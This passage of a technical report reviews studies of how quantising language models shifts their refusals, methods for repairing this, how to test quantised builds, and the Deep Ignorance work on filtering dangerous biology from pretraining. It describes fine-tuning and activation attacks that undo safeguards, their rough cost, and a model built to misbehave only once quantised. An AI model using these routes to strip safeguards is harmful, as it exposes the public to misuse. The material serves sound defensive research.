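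Kaya's results add to the doubt. Kaya made separate AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate fell by more than 20 points in both formats in Kadadekar's audit. On a set of disguised harmful requests, Kaya's AWQ build behaved much like the original, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The prompts differed from the audit's, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that neither format inevitably damages that model's refusals. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that failed altogether. On average, it gave each token of the original model's replies a probability about 11,000 times lower than the original did.

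Kadadekar's audit is thus weak evidence about AWQ and GPTQ as methods. It is much better evidence that a build can pass a quality test after losing its refusals, whatever caused the loss. People download particular builds, and such a test would miss a faulty one that still answers fluently.

### Other audits

Researchers have disagreed about how quantisation affects safety since at least 2024, when Hong and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*. Prosvirnin and colleagues cite its observation that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate four-bit quantisation sometimes preserves trustworthiness better than coarser compression does.

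In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantised variants of four models, covering six quantisation methods, on four safety benchmarks, including a new set of 1,067 questions. They also published human judgements of 4,268 replies. No method was consistently the safest across models, benchmarks and precision levels. AWQ was among the better choices at four bits, in sharp contrast to Kadadekar's audit.

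*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results. All four quantisation methods it tested made models less safe while largely preserving their usefulness. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of requests before quantisation and 42.4 per cent after four-bit AWQ. But the test also used more random word sampling for the quantised model. With the same sampling, the original gave harmful answers 29.8 per cent of the time, so AWQ itself added about 13 percentage points. The other three methods include fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even without quantisation. One of them, QLoRA, raised the same model's rate of harmful answers to 42.3 per cent with only ten harmless training examples.

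The largest of the recent comparisons is more favourable to AWQ. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 replies from nine models and used six other models as judges. With four-bit AWQ, the rate of harmful answers fell or stayed the same in seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards and whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Randomness in the choice of words was a bigger problem than quantisation because it made vulnerable models inconsistent about which requests they refused, which Kadadekar's fixed settings would not reveal.

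The choice of model may matter more than the choice of quantisation. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five unquantised models refused between 10.2 and 74.9 per cent of harmful medical requests, and quantising any one of them changed its refusal rate by far less than the gap between those figures. Two of the five became substantially less safe at four bits. One was Meditron-7B, a medical model that already refused few requests, whose rate fell from 10.2 to 7.3 per cent.

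These audits suggest that four-bit rounding usually weakens refusals only slightly, but occasionally by a lot. Losses as large as those Kadadekar reports seem unusual, though one bad build of a popular model could still reach many people.

### Larger models

None of Kadadekar's models has more than about seven billion weights, so the audit does not show whether models with 13 or 70 billion would behave the same way. Some evidence from 2026 covers larger models, but it concerns rounding the KV cache rather than the weights. The KV cache stores numbers about earlier tokens so that the model does not have to process them again as it writes. Operators sometimes round it to save memory.

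*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how rounding the cache affected refusals of 320 harmful requests. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights refused 63.4 per cent of them with an unrounded cache, 67.8 per cent at four bits and 50.0 per cent at two. Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights, refused 37.5 per cent with an unrounded cache, 38.4 per cent at four bits and 6.6 per cent at two. The much smaller Gemma-2-9B also held steady down to three bits and then fell from 72.8 to 13.4 per cent at two, so size gave no obvious protection.

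The effect also depended on the software. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one eight-bit cache format caused Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with 30.3 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that this was about 150 times the effect of simulated eight-bit rounding.

The average can also stay steady while many individual responses change. Mixtral refused 120 of the 320 requests before rounding and 123 with a four-bit cache, but it began to comply with 19 requests it had refused and to refuse 22 it had answered. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern when they tested 50 models with quantised weights for social bias. Up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and the responses a model had been least certain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to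 switch as the confident ones.

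## Why some 4-bit copies refuse more and others less, and how to repair them

Audits such as Kadadekar's show that quantisation sometimes changes a model's refusals, but they don't explain why one build refuses less and another more. Kaya tested two explanations in November 2026. One is that refusals are so delicate that any change to the weights as large as quantisation's disturbs them. The direction of the shift would then depend on the model, and all its builds should shift the same way. The other is that the effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave differently and each would need testing.

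### Why a changed answer proves little

Kaya studied Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. In the forced-start test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and checked whether the model kept complying. In the free-start test, the models wrote the whole reply to 400 adversarial requests, which disguise what they ask for. Another language model judged the results.

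The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same weights gave the same reply every time, but tiny changes to the weights altered many replies. An eight-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted ordinary text as well as the original, but only 8 per cent of its forced-start replies matched the original's exactly, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6 per cent of requests. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Many replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, and one different token near the start can change a refusal to compliance or the reverse.

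A single request that the original refused and the build answered is therefore weak evidence of damage. Kaya measured the net change instead:

shift = (requests only the build complied with − requests only the original complied with) / all requests

For the four-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B in the forced-start test, this is (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points. If quantisation had no net effect, the 101 changed verdicts would behave like coin tosses, and the two counts would typically differ by about √101, or 10, rather than the observed 35.

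### Two shifts in opposite directions

The 6.2-point figure is probably an underestimate. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written each reply. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The same build showed no significant shift on the free-start requests.

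Llama-3.2-3B did the reverse. Its four-bit build showed no shift in the forced-start test, but its compliance with the adversarial requests fell from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The original complied with 54 requests that the four-bit build did not, and the four-bit build complied with 13 that the original did not. The eight-bit build's drop of 1.3 points was small enough to be chance.

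Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. Its four-bit build had complied 10.0 points more often in an earlier trial on 200 other adversarial requests, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones. Llama-3.2-3B's drop had also been larger in the earlier trial, at 14.5 points. Effects picked out because they were the most striking in a first round of tests are likely to be smaller in a second.

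The Llama build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of adversarial ones, so it did not get better at recognising harm, though Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance. General damage to the model doesn't explain the shifts either. Four-bit rounding lowered the probability of each token in the original's harmless replies by about 4 per cent on average for Llama-3.2-3B and 13 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, yet Llama-3.2-3B had the larger shift as scored by the automated judge. Another four-bit format, MXFP4, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's probabilities by 23 per cent but barely changed its forced-start behaviour.

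### Rounding errors made to order

Kaya built models with artificial errors to separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern. The earlier example, in which four-bit rounding turned the weights 0.31, −0.80, 0.12 and 0.04 into 0.30, −0.80, 0.10 and 0.00, shows how this works.

| Version | Change to each weight | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | −0.01, 0, −0.02, −0.04 | 0.30, −0.80, 0.10, 0.00 |
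| Sign-flipped | +0.01, 0, +0.02, +0.04 | 0.32, −0.80, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Shuffled | −0.04, −0.01, 0, −0.02 | 0.27, −0.81, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Gaussian (random noise) | +0.03, −0.02, +0.02, −0.02 | 0.34, −0.82, 0.14, 0.02 |
| Half-size | −0.005, 0, −0.01, −0.02 | 0.305, −0.80, 0.11, 0.02 |

The first four sets of changes are equally large, since the squared changes in each set add up to 0.0021. If size alone mattered, they should affect refusals in the same way. For each of the two models that had shifted, Kaya made three shuffled versions, three Gaussian versions, and versions with half and twice the real error. The next table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

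| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign-flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The real error had a much larger effect, which grew almost in proportion to the error's size, and the estimate changed sign when Kaya flipped the error. This is good evidence that the error's pattern matters.

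The evidence is cleaner for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. An effect that depends on the pattern should reverse when the error does, while an effect that any disturbance would produce should stay the same. Half the difference between the real and sign-flipped results estimates the first kind, and half their sum estimates the second. For Llama-3.2-3B these are

(−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 and (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3

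so up to a third of its shift may be a general response to disturbance. Its three shuffled versions also averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift, and six random versions give only a rough idea of what random errors can do.

With even half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, although the average token probability fell by only about half a per cent. A text-prediction test would probably have missed the change.

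Other ways of rounding to about four bits had different effects. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift, at 4.8 points, but not Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M, the GGUF format that had also held up well in Kadadekar's audit, shifted neither model significantly. Its extra half bit per weight can't explain this, because another build with the same 5.0 bits per weight raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 points. Two audits of the same model can therefore disagree just because they tested different builds.

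Kaya could not establish what the real errors change inside the models, because movement along the refusal direction again predicted behaviour poorly. The sign-flipped errors did move the activations the opposite way from the real ones. But Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour changed in the forced-start test and not on the adversarial requests, even though its activations moved further on the adversarial requests. Doubling Llama-3.2-3B's error moved its activations towards compliance, yet produced the model's largest drop in compliance.

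The study covers three small models, and one person designed it and labelled the replies. Kaya kept the registered plan in a private repository, although its history is available on request. The results can't show how often refusals shift in four-bit builds, or whether larger models behave the same way. They do show that nobody can infer a build's refusals from its bit count or from how well it predicts text.

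### Q-resafe, step by step

If the pattern of the error matters, a developer can try to correct the error afterwards or look for a rounding that leaves refusals alone. Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues published alongside their 2025 safety tests, takes the first approach. It retrains part of the quantised model to answer more like the original:

1. Give the same prompts to both models, and label the original's answer as better and the quantised model's as worse. Nobody has to write or grade example answers.
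2. Score each weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the prediction error at that weight, ignoring the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, and a weight of 0.8 with a slope of 0.01 scores 0.008. By default, the top 60 per cent count as critical for safety.
3. Train the model to prefer the better answers, changing only the critical weights.
4. Round the changes to the same low precision and add them to the quantised weights. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps, because the set of critical weights changes during training.

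Step 3 uses a standard form of preference training, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log r_better − log r_worse])

Here r is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before the repair, β sets how strongly these ratios affect the loss, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the better answer becomes twice as probable and the worse one half as probable, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

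Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The table gives the results for a four-bit Llama as they let Q-resafe change more of the weights, using harmless training prompts. Before quantisation, the model gave harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of the requests.

| Weights Q-resafe could change | Harmful answers (%) | GPU hours | Score on a graded conversation test |
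|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Q-resafe repairs the model well here, mainly because of its preference training. Ordinary preference training on the same kind of data brought one four-bit build down to 2.4 per cent and another to 1.5, while Q-resafe reached 2.4 and 1.6. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours each time, compared with 3.8 and 9.6 for ordinary preference training, so choosing which weights to update saves computing but adds no safety. Rounding may not have caused all the damage, since the starting figure of 42.2 per cent almost matches Chen and colleagues' result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes the model as well as rounding it.

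Repair was harder at lower precision. With Q-resafe, the rate of harmful answers was 5.9 per cent at three bits and 12.4 per cent at two.

For AWQ builds, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and simply kept the critical weights at 16 bits. Averaged over six ways of sampling words, the original Llama gave harmful answers 24.6 per cent of the time, the plain AWQ build 36.4 per cent, and the protected build 25.0 per cent. However, this protection uses up much of the memory that quantisation saves. If 60 per cent of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take four, the average is

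0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

and a model with eight billion weights needs 11.2 gigabytes instead of four, before counting the scales or a record of which weights are which.

Nobody outside the team appears to have published a test of the full method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) comes closest, but it rebuilt only the scoring step, using it to choose which weights of Llama-3.1-8B to keep at 16 bits. With 60 per cent of the weights kept, 3.8 per cent of answers were harmful on one English test, compared with 6.0 per cent for plain AWQ and 6.1 per cent for the original model. On another, the figures were 8.3, 9.0 and 9.7 per cent. AWQ had not made this model less safe on either test, so there was no damage to repair.

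Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a different score, which favours weights that matter for safety and fairness but not for general ability. The results are mostly positive, but some are implausibly good. In Arabic, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 31.9 per cent of harmful requests, the AWQ build to 24.7 per cent and the protected build to 89.1 per cent. Keeping more of the original weights should bring a copy closer to the original, so it is hard to see how that alone could make the copy 57 points safer than the original.

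### Quantisers that aim for safety

A standard quantiser is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible, with no extra weight on errors that affect refusals. Two recent methods add safety as an explicit goal.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compare the quantised model with the finished chat model and with the pretrained model it came from. Suppose the pretrained model would begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 60 per cent of the time and with "I" 10 per cent of the time, while the chat model does so 5 and 80 per cent of the time. Most other words have similar probabilities in both, so the large differences show what post-training changed. The method, CAQ, minimises

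loss = distance from the chat model − α × distance from the pretrained model

and measures the second distance only over the 500 tokens on which the two models differ most. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts how the program rescales and rotates them before rounding.

Wee and colleagues quantised both weights and activations to four bits, which is a demanding setting. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe and unsafe behaviour, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 before quantisation, 57.5 with the best rival method and 60.1 with CAQ. General ability was about the same with both methods. CAQ's gain over the best rival was only 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. Even the 2.6-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B may be an overestimate, because they chose α = 0.75 after trying five values, and the other four gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0. SafetyBench also tests whether a model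 can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses, although CAQ did improve Qwen2-7B's resistance to harmful requests in a separate test.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantisation to restore refusals that a model lost in fine-tuning. It first trains a simple classifier on each layer of the original model to separate activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. The quantiser then adjusts its scales and cut-offs to reproduce the fine-tuned model's activations on harmless requests and to push those on harmful requests further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where a refusal is more likely. The penalty for a harmful request is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its position relative to the boundary, so the penalty falls from 2.13 at s = −2, on the harmless side, to 0.13 at s = 2.

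Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful. Without a defence, its harmful score averaged 37.3 per cent. The best rival method lowered this to 12.7 and Q-realign to 7.6, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But they worked mainly at eight bits, so the result does not show that the method can repair damage from four-bit rounding. It is still separate support for Kaya's finding, since the choice of rounding can evidently make a model refuse more.

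### Safety training that tolerates small changes

A developer could also prepare the model before anyone quantises it, which would help with builds that the developer never sees. In May 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added a short second stage to ordinary safety training. It nudges the weights in a random direction v and then in the opposite direction, measures the safety loss at both points, and estimates the slope from the difference:

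estimated slope = [loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

In a model with one weight, let v = 1 and β = 0.1. If the loss is 0.5 after the upward nudge and 0.3 after the downward one, the estimated slope is (0.5 − 0.3) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, so training lowers the weight. Because the method never uses the loss at θ itself, it searches for weights whose neighbours are also safe. Liu and colleagues disturbed or quantised one layer at a time, then applied the method to the layers where this harmed safety most.

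Three measures of harmful answers from a four-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct were initially 21.0, 18.3 and 22.8 per cent. A hundred steps of ordinary safety training lowered them to 9.0, 8.3 and 13.7, and the new stage lowered them to 9.0, 7.3 and 10.0, so most of the benefit came from ordinary training. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case the new stage changed the totals by 0, 3 and 11 replies. Kaya's eight-bit builds show that a few replies can easily change by chance. The new stage's gains were clearer when the activations also had four bits, where the measures fell by 2.3, 7.3 and 4.3 points.

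Choosing particular layers did not clearly help. With four-bit weights, the figures were even lower when Liu and colleagues applied the new stage to every layer (6.7, 5.7 and 8.3 per cent), though choosing layers worked better when the activations also had four bits. Kaya's results suggest that training against random nudges may not protect a model against the rounding of a particular build, because random errors averaged out to almost nothing in those models while real rounding errors caused consistent shifts.

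The methods differ in what they need, and some of it is available only to the original developer.

| Method | What it needs | Reported extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | The original model and a set of prompts | 1.2 GPU hours |
| Critical Weight Protection | The original model, 128 examples for each quality it protects, and memory for the 16-bit weights | One round of scoring |
| CAQ | The chat model, its pretrained version and ordinary text | 26 minutes on a data-centre chip, 4 more than the method it builds on |
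| Q-realign | The original chat model and a set of harmful requests | Under 40 minutes on a gaming card |
| Training with random nudges | Safety training data and the means to train the full model | 2.5 minutes after 19 minutes of ordinary safety training |

Apart from the partial test of Q-resafe, all the evidence for these repair methods comes from their inventors. The experiments with TAR are a good reason to wait for independent results, although the repair methods face an easier problem, because rounding does not adapt to a defence as an attacker does.

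### Testing a build

Users can tell whether a quantised build needs repair by comparing it with the original. The test should use the exact file, software and settings that people will use. A build with sound weights can still fail if the operator also rounds the KV cache, as DeepSeek-7B did with a three-bit cache in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Testing only the original is also unsafe because, as Kaya notes, someone can design a model to misbehave only after it is quantised.

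The original model and its four-bit copy should receive the same requests, and enough of them to distinguish a real shift in the refusal rate from chance. In Kaya's four-bit builds of the two models that shifted, 18 per cent of verdicts changed. At that rate, a test with 100 requests would have about 18 changed verdicts, and chance alone would typically shift the refusal rate by √18 / 100, or about 4 points. The test therefore couldn't reliably detect a real shift much smaller than 8 points. With 500 requests, the typical chance shift falls to about 2 points. Testing an eight-bit build as well shows how much the rate moves under a change that should be harmless.

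Eight-bit copies also need careful testing. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights. With one common eight-bit method, which also rounds the activations, the replies depended on which other requests the computer was processing at the same time. When they shuffled the order of 520 harmful requests, only 4 per cent of one model's replies stayed the same, and 35 replies changed between refusal and non-refusal. Keeping the order fixed removes this source of variation.

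The way a tester counts refusals can also create a shift that did not happen. For a program that searches for refusal phrases,

recorded rate = share of refusals it finds × true rate + share of other replies it miscounts × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the original and the build both refuse 60 per cent of requests, and the program never counts other replies as refusals. If it detects 90 per cent of the original's refusals but only 80 per cent of the build's, because the build words them differently, it records rates of 54 and 48 per cent. The build then appears to refuse six percentage points less often, but the difference comes entirely from the program's missed refusals.

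Abbas and colleagues found errors of this kind in practice. Their first phrase search missed one model family's refusals because those models used curly apostrophes. The corrected search showed a 4.7-point fall in refusals at four bits. After they adjusted the results using labels from two people, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful answers had risen by only 2.6 points. Even these estimates depend on the automated labels being equally reliable for the original and 4-bit models, and a sample of 100 labelled replies was too small to confirm that. They recommend that people label both models' replies wherever the outcome changed, as Kaya did in the forced-start test.

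A tester should also include harmless requests, because a build that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. Among Abbas and colleagues' four-bit builds, needless refusals rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. The tester should also vary how the harmful requests are tested. Kaya found a clear shift in Qwen2.5-3B only after writing the start of the model's reply, and in Llama-3.2-3B only when the model started the reply itself. The language of the request can matter just as much. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers by 4.6 points in English and 16.5 in Arabic.

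If a build fails, the easiest remedy is to try another one. Kaya recommends eight bits where memory allows, since none of the eight-bit builds in that study shifted significantly. If memory is too limited for eight bits, a different four-bit format may be enough, but it needs the same test.

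## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A repaired build may refuse as reliably as the original model, but it also retains nearly all of the original's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing text about weapons-related biology from the training data. They trained models from scratch on what remained, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining, but they could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

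### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers did not work with real weapons information. They targeted expert biology that is closely related to weapons but harmless in itself, which is also what the biology questions in WMDP test. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of about 15,000 research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
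2. A classifier reads the documents that the first stage flagged and estimates how likely each one is to contain the targeted knowledge. Documents above a chosen threshold go, and the rest stay.

The first stage takes little compute because it only looks up words. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the documents about the targeted subject. But only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about that subject, so the classifier is meant to identify the others and keep them in the training data.

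O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested two versions. The strong filter used the keyword list alone and discarded everything it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a final part with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main part but added the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The classifier's threshold was still strict, at an estimated probability of just over 1 per cent that a document contained dangerous material. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of documents from the main part, so the strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless text.

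Filtering cost little compared with training. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training one model took about 3.14 × 10²²:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² = 0.0083, or 0.83 per cent

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to make up for what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount of training so that the unfiltered model could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions. They did not turn any of the models into chat assistants, so the filtered models had no trained refusals, and any protection had to come from what they did not know.

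### Why the multiple-choice scores were misleading

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the answer choices, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. The unfiltered model scored 73 per cent on those 405 questions and only 43 per cent on the other 868, so the researchers dropped the 405.

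They also used a stricter format, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. A program gives it the question and calculates how probable it finds each answer separately. Long answers would be at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total probability, so the program averages over the tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here the ps are the probabilities the model gives to the n tokens of an answer. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The first is more probable as a whole (0.10 against 0.064), but the second has the higher score (−0.92 against −1.15), so it counts as the model's choice. This format leaves out questions that need the full list of options, such as those with "all of the above".

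The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any attack. The general tests cover academic knowledge, everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and common sense.

| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

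In the stricter format, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, even after the guessable questions were removed. They may have done this partly by eliminating wrong answers, but the filter may also have missed some of the relevant knowledge. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice does not explain the filtered models' lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

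Filtering barely changed general ability. Compared with no filter, the strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it slightly.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect from a test at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they measure it from the level of random guessing:

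(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The test also showed that filters are hard to judge in advance. One classifier did best at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless, but when the researchers added it as a second stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than an unfiltered one. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

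### Circuit breaking, and what harmless fine-tuning does to it

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had been the most tamper-resistant of the methods applied after pretraining in earlier tests. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights to keep the model's activations the same on harmless text. On text about the unwanted subject, it trains the same weights to turn the activations at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. For example, the training might move activations of (3, 4) to (4, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 4) because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

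Before any fine-tuning, the two approaches worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better when the program scored each answer separately. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on ordinary text unrelated to the subject. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Qi and colleagues had found the same weakness in TAR, so the knowledge must still have been in that model's weights too. A filtered model does not contain the knowledge, so such training cannot uncover it.

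### Ten thousand steps

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on research papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest attack in the comparable earlier studies they list lasted 3,000 steps. They ran their own attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the circuit-broken ones.

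Filtering did less well against attacks that disturb the model's activations while it runs. These attacks raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but they did not work when the evaluation scored each answer separately. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted them better.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as taking up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, so the models may have regained some of the knowledge before then. They also estimate that an attack costs $50. Their four runs together took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, which is 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run. They round this up to 10 and assume a price of $5 per chip-hour.

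The attack undid the most durable safeguard anyone had tested at this scale, using only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In the final version of "Deep Ignorance", O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

Deep Ignorance predicts that data will be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. The WMDP questions and their accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how well an attack works with a smaller or cheaper collection. The protection may also be weakest where the omitted material is already public, because an attacker then only has to gather it.

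### Reading what the model never learned

A model does not need to remember a fact that is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of research papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who could read the summary. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Filtering has the same weakness whenever a model can search the web or a library of documents (known as retrieval).

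A model with both filtered training data and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. But every combination of defences failed when the attack used both fine-tuning and the summary. Fine-tuning presumably disabled the circuit breaking, and the summary supplied what the filter had removed.

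How much a search tool weakens filtering depends on what the model adds to the documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document for the model can also read it themselves. But a capable model might combine many documents or explain them to a beginner. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

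In an undated post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that even aggressive filtering will stop being enough as models improve. A model that reasons better can do more with the same document. Tse and colleagues count filtering among the most durable defences available, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use retrieval to its advantage. It could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted researcher is using it. In the earlier example, the bank's model that never learned chess could consult a chess book for approved customers. This would remove one of the main drawbacks of a capability limit, but only where the company controls what the model can read.

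O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude write two false versions of the research papers, one with errors a non-expert would not notice and one with drastic changes, and added these to the final part of pretraining. On the multiple-choice test, this made the models slightly slower to learn the subject during an attack. On the other measures, it did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The papers may also have contradicted one another too much to teach any consistent false belief.

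### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering has worked much less well on toxic language and on willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien et al. cite two studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models that had seen it. O'Brien et al. also attacked two of Maini et al.'s chat models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

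O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what a model has to learn. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work it out. Being rude or compliant takes no special information, so a model can probably learn either from many kinds of text. It may also need to have seen toxic language to recognise and reject it. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but the evidence on dispositions comes from small models.

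If this is right, filtering cannot replace refusal training. Declining a request is a disposition, so a filtered model may still try to answer a dangerous question, but answer it badly. A developer who wants the model to decline still has to train it to do so, and that refusal will have all the weaknesses of any trained refusal.

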